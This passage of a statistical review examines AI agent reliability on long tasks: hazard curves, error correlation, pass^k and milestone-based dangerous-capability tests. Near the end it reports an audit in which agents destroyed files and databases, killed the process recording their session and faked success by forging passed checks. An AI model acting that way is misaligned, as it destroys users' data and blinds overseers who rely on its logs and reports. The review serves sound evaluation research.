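The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will take about six months to go from 50% to 80% success at a given task length, and about 22 months to go from 50% to 99%.

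Ord judged by eye that this one-parameter curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Ord took the fit as a sign that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

A constant hazard is only weak evidence that agents recover poorly, because agents that recover well can have one too. In the three-state chain of clean, contaminated and failed runs, suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Agents in this chain repair five out of six contaminations, yet after about ten steps their chance of failure is almost constant, at 0.46% per step.

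People didn't fit the half-life model. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

### From a constant hazard to a declining one

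In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds a shape parameter k to the half-life model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

The hazard at length t is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant if k = 1, rises with length if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

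This convinced Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Newer models had a lower hazard than older ones at every length, but about the same k.

With the 50% horizon held fixed, a lower k means less success on short tasks and more on long ones:

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
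| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k shortens the tasks that an agent can complete with high reliability. If k = 0.6 still holds for models with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, their 80% horizon is 4.1 hours, compared with 8.7 hours at k = 1, and their 99% horizon is 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes.

Those last figures are very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares several curves by how well they predict results on tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve did about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. But the curves disagree about very short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and the data don't show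 which is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

A value of k below 1 can also come from flaws in the measurement. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a few such failures flatten the curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into passes. If a model has a small chance of failing a task of any length, for instance by misreading the instructions, a Weibull fit will show a high hazard at the start.

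Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. METR estimates that one person's time is within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length in only 80% of cases. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the Weibull horizons imply a k of about 0.50 before the correction and 0.66 after. Noise may therefore explain some of the decline in hazard but probably not all of it, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

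Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for models changes with human time, rather than assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this view, the hazard is close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes and higher afterwards, so the smooth decline in the Weibull curve is at best an average.

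### How the hazard can fall when errors raise the risk

The hazard of a first error can decline even though there is evidence that errors make further errors more likely. That hazard covers only runs that have had no errors so far, and error-prone runs leave that group early.

Suppose that half of all runs have a 0.2% chance of a first error at each step and the other half a 5% chance. In both halves, the chance of an error rises to 30% for the rest of the run once there has been one. No run ever becomes safer, but the averages move in opposite directions:

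| Step | Runs still clean before this step | First-error hazard | Chance of an error, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 49% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 100 | 41% | 0.2% | 18% |

By step 100, more than 99% of the clean runs come from the safer half. This effect is well known in survival statistics, where a group's death rate can fall over time simply because the frailest members die first.

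Ord had raised the same possibility in 2025 for METR's tasks. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, each can have a constant hazard while the average over all tasks declines. In one case the match is exact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, 59 and 15 minutes, correspond to β ≈ 1 in METR's formula. Now suppose that every task has a constant hazard λ, and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging the survival curves gives

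∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is METR's curve with β = 1. The average hazard is then 1/(h + t), so it halves between the start and the 59-minute mark although no single task has a declining hazard. It falls with t in the same way as the first-error hazard in Pólya's urn.

In METR's data, success rates vary greatly between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

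Selection can also explain at least part of the difference between people and models. METR fits a separate curve for each model, but its human curve combines people of unequal ability, which lowers k even if each person has a constant hazard. People may also be better at correcting their mistakes, as Ord suggests, but the lower k isn't enough to show this.

### Comparing tasks is different from following a run

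Each point on METR's curves is a different task, plotted by how long people took and scored only at the end, so the curves don't track an agent's progress through a task. METR stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions.

The "hazard per minute" therefore compares shorter tasks with longer ones. An agent might either understand a task in its first minute and always finish it, or misunderstand it and always fail. If it misunderstood longer tasks more often, its success rate would fall with length, and one could calculate a hazard for the tenth hour from the curve even though all of the risk was in the first minute.

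METR's tasks also don't test Ord's example of Monday's and Tuesday's work, because METR leaves out tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are meant to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault.

Data on steps within runs are less uniform. In the failed software runs of TRAVERSE, the first errors came late, which doesn't suggest a hazard that falls from the start. Even comparing short and long tasks at the same step can mislead if long tasks are often harder from their opening steps, as in Ruiqi Zhao's paired experiments.

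### 23,392 runs of ten open models

Khanal, Tao and Zhou built 396 tasks for *Beyond pass@1* (April 2026) and divided them into four groups by how long they would take a person, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed episodes. With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

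Khanal and colleagues also divided each task into three to six weighted subtasks and gave partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of task | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software but barely changed in document processing, probably because the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict how many steps a model needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. People spend much of the document task reading, which a model does in one step.

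Success on short tasks did not reliably predict success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B solved 74.7% of the short tasks and 54.5% of the very long ones, while Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% and 34.3%. The second harness, which let agents keep notes, did not clearly help any model on the two longer groups of tasks and lowered Kimi K2.5's partial credit by 0.14. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the steps and context that the notes used up.

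Khanal and colleagues also report "meltdowns", in which an agent lapses into incoherent behaviour. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, at 19% of episodes on very long tasks. MiniMax M2.5 had 13%, and most weaker models had none. The researchers explain the meltdowns as a side effect of ambitious strategies.

A simpler explanation is that the measure tracks varied tool use rather than meltdowns. It calculates the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which is high when the calls are spread over many tools. An episode counts as a meltdown if the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen. With five calls, that requires at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests could qualify, while one that repeats a single call for the rest of the run has an entropy of zero. Khanal and colleagues leave checking the measure against human labels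 to future work. The 19% is therefore a better measure of how varied DeepSeek V3's tool use was than of how often it broke down.

### Do correlated errors make long tasks harder?

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with length than independent errors would allow, and that the cause is positive correlation between errors. They derive an upper limit on the chance of completing T steps without an error. If each step fails with probability ε, and the covariance between any two failures is ρε², the limit is

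exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

More correlation lowers this limit, so long tasks would become exponentially less likely to succeed.

A two-step example shows that the formula is wrong. If each step fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, 81% of runs have no failures. If the two steps fail together in 6% of runs instead of 1%, the share of runs with at least one failure is 10% + 10% − 6% = 14%, so 86% have none. The covariance is then 0.05, and the formula gives an upper limit of 78%, which is below the true value of 86%.

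In general, for two steps,

P(no failure) = (1 − ε)² + covariance,

so positive correlation makes clean runs more common, as in Pólya's urn with a fixed average error rate. In longer tasks, the correlation between pairs doesn't settle the matter by itself. But if runs differ in their error rate and steps are otherwise independent, the share of clean runs is always at least (1 − ε)^T.

Khanal and colleagues give a better argument in words, which is that an agent tends to persist in an error instead of recovering. This reduces success only compared with an agent that repairs its errors. Their baseline, (1 − ε)^T, already assumes that any error makes the task fail, so nothing that happens after an error could push success below it.

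Their data don't show a faster decline overall either, although both of their examples do. If long tasks have four times as many steps as short ones, Qwen3 30B's 75.8% success rate on short tasks implies 33.0% on long ones, but the actual figure was 22.2%. If medium tasks are twice as long as short ones, the prediction for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks was 28.6%, but the result was 12.1%. When the same factors are applied to all ten models, five did worse than predicted on medium tasks, four did better and one was almost exactly on the prediction. On long tasks, eight of the ten did better than predicted, including Mistral Nemo.

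A Weibull curve with k below 1 falls steeply at first and then levels off. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce this shape, because the average success rate raised to the fourth power is lower than the average of each task's success rate raised to the fourth power. The comparison therefore can't establish how errors within a run depend on one another.

As further evidence that steps are correlated, Khanal and colleagues point to runs that ended before the agent had completed a single subtask. These rose from 1% of short tasks to 25% of very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. But GLM-4.5 Air failed only a third of its very long tasks, so about three quarters of those failures came before the first subtask was done, and later subtasks can't have caused them. The figures fit better with long tasks being harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments.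 The study's limit of 120,000 input tokens per episode may also have stopped some agents that were still reading.

Longer tasks can make an agent's results more variable simply by lowering its success rate. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and it is largest at p = 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% to 83.2%, which raises p(1 − p) by a factor of 2.2 without any change in how the agent behaves. Khanal and colleagues find that the strongest models' results vary about 2.5 times as much on the two longer groups of tasks as on the two shorter ones. They treat this as a mark of capability, but an increase of about this size can come from the lower success rate alone.

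### Survival from turn to turn

To learn how risk changes within a run, researchers have to record when each run fails. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this for 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take one marshmallow, which ended the run. Agents that waited to the end got two. Eight models played under 64 conditions, which varied the agent's assigned age and craving, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

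Let h_i(t) be the chance that agent i gives in at step t, having waited until then. Bogdanov and colleagues model it as

log[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = α_t + X_i·β,

where α_t is a separate term for each step and X_i describes the model and the conditions. Unlike a half-life or Weibull curve, this lets the hazard take any shape over time, although it assumes that each condition shifts the log-odds equally at every step.

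The initial rate of giving in was 6.2%, and the total over the whole task was 17.6%. If the initial rate refers to the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the remaining 19, roughly a ninth of its starting value. (The paper's count of 14,025 agents that gave in is 16.6% of all runs, which would make the later hazard slightly lower still.)

This is a decline in actual steps, but selection could again produce much of it, because these totals pool all the models and conditions. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B tended to give in early, so the agents still waiting later came increasingly from steadier models. The agents' stated reasons changed in a way consistent with selection. Craving accounted for 42.6% of the decisions to give in during the first six steps and 16.0% during the last six, while fatigue rose to 19.7%. Individual agents may have changed their reasoning as they waited, or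 the impulsive ones may have already given in.

Giving in is also an unusual kind of failure, because it is a choice rather than a mistake in carrying out work. It ends the run at once, so the study can measure how long agents keep to a plan but not what they do after their first error.

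## What does an average over many runs say about one episode?

Success rates and hazard curves are averages over many runs, but someone who gives an agent a long task usually gets only one run. How well an average describes that run depends on how the errors within it are related. It helps to keep three numbers apart:

- the average error rate over many episodes
- the average error rate along one very long episode
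- the chance that a single episode goes badly, for example by containing five or more errors

If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the average error rate over many episodes equals the average within one episode, and you can calculate the chance of a bad episode from it. If errors depend on one another, the average over many episodes can stay at 1% while the average within one episode and the chance of a bad episode change a great deal.

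### When one long run represents them all

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define ergodicity for the rewards that an agent collects, and the definition works equally well for errors. Let x_i(t) be 1 if step t of episode i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The process is ergodic if, with probability 1,

lim (N→∞) [x_1(t) + … + x_N(t)] / N = lim (T→∞) [x_i(1) + … + x_i(T)] / T

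for every step t and every episode i. The left side averages over episodes at one step, and the right side averages over the steps of one episode. A process is asymptotically ergodic if the two sides agree once the episodes have run long enough for their starting conditions to stop mattering.

Baumann and colleagues prove that a Markov chain with finitely many states is asymptotically ergodic if it always ends up in the same group of connected states, wherever it starts, and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. The two-state chain of correct and wrong steps meets both conditions, because an agent can always err and always recover. The influence of any one error soon fades, so every sufficiently long run has the same share of wrong steps.

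Pólya's urn is not ergodic, because each run settles at its own error rate. Baumann and colleagues say that ergodicity generally breaks when the reward at one step depends on earlier rewards. Such dependence doesn't always break it, since all runs of Friedman's urn settle at the same share even though each draw depends on the run's whole history.

An ergodic process can still be dangerous. In the chain with clean, contaminated and failed runs, no run leaves the failed state, so every run eventually fails and the two averages converge to the same failure rate, 100%. But a user needs to know how likely a run is to fail within the hundred steps that the task takes, which can't be inferred from ergodicity.

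Baumann and colleagues illustrate ruin with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route is crowded and takes 10 steps. On average, one trip in a hundred along it ends with a passer-by wrecking the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route lasts only 100 trips on average, and the per-trip average leaves out the deliveries it can no longer make. The expected total over a long period accounts for those lost deliveries, and after about 1,900 time steps it is higher for the safe route. Expected values can therefore show the safe route's advantage here if they are calculated over the whole period instead of per trip.

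### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

In a bet devised by the physicist Ole Peters, the expected value is misleading even over many rounds. A player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

The average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,150, but the median player has 0.52 left, and only 14% of players are ahead. The mean is high because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

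Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, let a program learn how much of its wealth to stake each round. They trained it in the usual way, to maximise expected winnings, and then tested it in 100 games of 1,000 rounds. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they played the same strategy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. The 100 games gave a poor estimate even of the mean, because they included too few of the rare games whose large winnings dominate it.

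They then rewarded the program for increasing the logarithm of its wealth, and the median rose to 5,645. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so when the stake is a fixed fraction of wealth, the average gain in log wealth per round is the same across many players as over one player's long game. The best fraction is a quarter, which earns a typical player about 0.6% a round.

Agents' errors only partly resemble this bet. In the bet, all players face the same odds, and nearly all who stake everything are ruined. In Pólya's urn, most runs do better than the average and a few do much worse. A company that runs thousands of separate episodes and pays about the same for every error can still budget with the average, but a customer with one episode needs to know how widely episodes differ.

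### How many independent steps is an episode worth?

If the urn starts with 1 error ball and 99 success balls and gains 10 balls after every draw, its average error rate is 1%, but about 6% of episodes would settle at an error rate above 5%. The table compares this urn with independent errors and with a two-state Markov chain that has the same average error rate and the same 10% chance of an error right after an error.

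| | Independent errors | Markov chain | Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate over many episodes | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average along one endless episode | 1% | 1% | Differs between episodes |
| Chance of at least 5 errors in 100 steps | 0.3% | About 1% | 7% |
| Independent steps that 100 steps are worth | 100 | 83 | 10 |

The last row gives the effective sample size, the number of independent steps that would estimate the average error rate equally well. If every pair of steps in an episode has correlation r, then n steps are worth

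n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. In this urn r is 1/11, so 100 steps are worth 100 / (1 + 9) = 10. Even an endless episode would be worth only 11. A longer episode reveals more about its own error rate but hardly anything more about the average, which only further episodes can show.

The difference matters for real data. In TRAVERSE's software runs, 4.3% of the 17,117 steps are wrong. The standard error of that figure would be 0.16 percentage points if the steps were independent. Assuming all runs have the average length, it would be 0.23 points under the Markov chain fitted to these runs and 0.54 points under the fitted urn model. The observed share of error-free runs lay between the two models' predictions, so the true standard error may also lie between 0.23 and 0.54 points.

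An evaluator can estimate the standard error of the error rate without choosing between the models, by repeatedly resampling whole episodes and recalculating the rate each time. This method allows for any dependence within episodes. A report should also give the number of episodes and how the errors were spread among them, such as how many episodes had none and how many had five or more.

### More runs are not more tasks

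The same problem arises one level up, when an evaluator runs each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. If there are M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + q/(NM).

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate. Extra runs reduce only the second term, since reducing the first requires adding tasks.

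One simulation covered 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the tasks' success rates could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Even with unlimited runs of each task, a sample of 20 such tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points.

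These larger standard errors apply when an evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, differences between them add no uncertainty, and the standard error is 2.0 points. The pooled figure of 2.5 is wrong in both cases.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. In experiments by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate of ten models on short tasks (94.9%) but only the fourth highest on very long ones (66.7%). A benchmark of mostly short tasks would rank this model too high for a user with long tasks, and adding more runs would not correct the error.

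An average can also rise while an agent gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines were probably noise, since only 46 tasks showed a change, up or down, that was clearly larger than chance variation.

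### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is meant for work in which an agent has to succeed every time, such as customer service. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k. The two are easy to confuse, and Khanal and colleagues quote a pass^8 figure from τ-bench as pass@8.

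In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and follows the company's rules. An episode succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. These figures are dated, but they show how the measure works.

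If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or 2%. If GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual value is higher than 2% because the tasks differed in difficulty, and lower than 61% because the agent's results varied between attempts at the same task.

Differences between tasks raise the average chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 32.4% of the time, so its average success rate is 61.2%. On the easier tasks, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. On the harder ones, it almost never does. The average is about 22%, roughly eleven times the 2% it would be if the agent solved every task 61.2% of the time.

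The reason is that p^k curves upwards as p rises, so easy tasks gain more than hard tasks lose. For any set of tasks, if attempts at the same task are independent,

average of p^k ≥ (average of p)^k,

with equality for k above 1 only if all tasks have the same success rate. This is the same effect that makes error-free runs more common when runs differ in quality. It also means that a drop from 61% to 25% is evidence of inconsistency, but of much less inconsistency than the average success rate would imply if all tasks were equally hard.

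A limited number of attempts requires some care. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^8 on average. The unbiased estimate is very noisy for one task, since one fewer success would have made it zero, but it becomes useful when averaged over many tasks.

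We can't tell from either estimate why attempts differ. Yao and colleagues made the agent as predictable as its settings allowed but let the simulated customer vary its wording, so much of the variation in their results may come from how the agent responded to what the customer said. If an agent fails with one customer in three, the company sees it fail a third of the time, but a customer whose way of asking always causes trouble sees it fail every time.

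### Scores for consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates leave out most of what engineers mean by reliability. They propose twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They used these measures to test 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, running every task five times. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks, which contained errors such as wrong answer keys that can make a good agent seem to fail consistently.

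Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents coped better with injected faults, such as tools that timed out.

The measure of consistent outcomes needs careful reading. For a task with success rate p, it is

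(2p − 1)²,

averaged over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one isn't. If a new model solves half the time a task that its predecessor never solved, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. This may be part of why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and why better models showed so little gain. A user would want to see the success rate for each task beside the score, because the score doesn't separate a dependable agent from one that dependably fails.

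### What forty failures can prove

Evaluators often have to estimate the risk of a harmful event that has never happened in their tests. If an agent completes 100 independent episodes without the event, it could still happen in up to about 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence. If each episode has 100 steps, treating all 10,000 steps as independent would give a limit of 0.03% per step, which the data might not support.

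The calculation is harder when harm requires several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where success is the bad outcome. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent from a prepared state before each one, and records whether the agent reaches it. Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test two early Gemini models. In one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

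How much reassurance those 40 failures give depends on what happens after a failed attempt in real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. At 97.5% confidence, they found:

| What a failed attempt does | Attempts that the same record supports |
|---|---|
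| Erases all progress | 169 |
| Leaves progress in place | 10 |

These limits are the highest success rates under which 40 failures would still happen at least 2.5% of the time. If all four milestones are equally hard, that rate is 8.8%, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 1/40. An agent that loses all progress when it fails needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a streak could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of getting one is at most about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and at 8.8% per attempt, its chance of having them passes 1% after eleven attempts.

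A computer search of all combinations of success rates raised the limit with full resets from 169 to 185 but left the limit of 10 unchanged. Saved files, notes and checkpoints therefore reduce how much failed tests can rule out, even though they help an agent recover from errors in ordinary work.

Both limits assume that nothing in an agent's history raises its chance of success above the rate in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a small example in which this assumption fails. Suppose that a task has two milestones, and that a hidden feature of each run determines whether the agent succeeds at every attempt, which happens with probability r, or at none. Testing each milestone separately from a fresh start would give a success rate of r. If the milestones were independent, the chance of completing both would be r², but the true chance is r.

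At r = 1%, the first two steps both go the same rare way in one run in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand. For the urn with an average of 1% and 10 added balls, the chance is 1% × 10%, or one in a thousand. The tests would look the same in all three cases, because each test starts a new run and so can't detect what carries over between steps of the same run.

The tests don't check the assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. A prepared state may differ from the state an agent reaches on its own, and an agent may learn from its attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can be lower than the success rates of complete runs. The figures of 169 and 10 are therefore best read as a comparison between two conditions, not as safe limits for those models.

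### Harm that success rates leave out

Most of the measures so far count a run as a success or a failure, so they miss harm done on the way to a correct result. τ-bench can mark an episode as successful even if the agent issued a refund without the confirmation that the company's rules require.

Rahman and colleagues looked for such harm in the audit that found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search flagged suspicious actions, and a language model then reviewed the whole run to judge whether each action was necessary for the task, whether it was reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. None of the 65 was necessary, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Most destroyed files, data or databases. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was trying to free up resources. One agent deleted the installed packages of its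 own environment. Another killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored that run as solved.

The count is uncertain because it depends on the judging model, and it may be too low. Rahman and colleagues report that a simple pattern search misses 77% of the unsafe actions, and their own keyword search may also have missed some. They separately found agents that faked success, for example by submitting placeholder code or forging a passed check.

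About 1,150 of the runs counted as solved, and 3 to 14 of those (0.3% to 1.2%) had permanently destroyed something. Counting them all as failures would hardly change a benchmark score. But if the same rate applied to independent episodes in real use, someone who received 100 solved tasks would have a 23% to 71% chance of at least one such loss. These were benchmark runs by models from 2025, so the calculation is an illustration and not an estimate of the risk from current agents.

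Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could otherwise offset those catastrophes with high scores on other measures. Their separate safety score still contains an average. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent with a severe violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also report the two component scores, one for how often violations occur and one for how severe they are, and these differ between the two agents.

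Even a count of severe violations is little help in predicting who will suffer them. If agents delete data mainly when a disk is nearly full, a user who is always short of space is at risk in every episode, while someone with plenty of space has almost no risk. The average over both users doesn't match the risk to either. Adding a hundred runs on machines with empty disks would lower the average without making the user who is short of space any safer.
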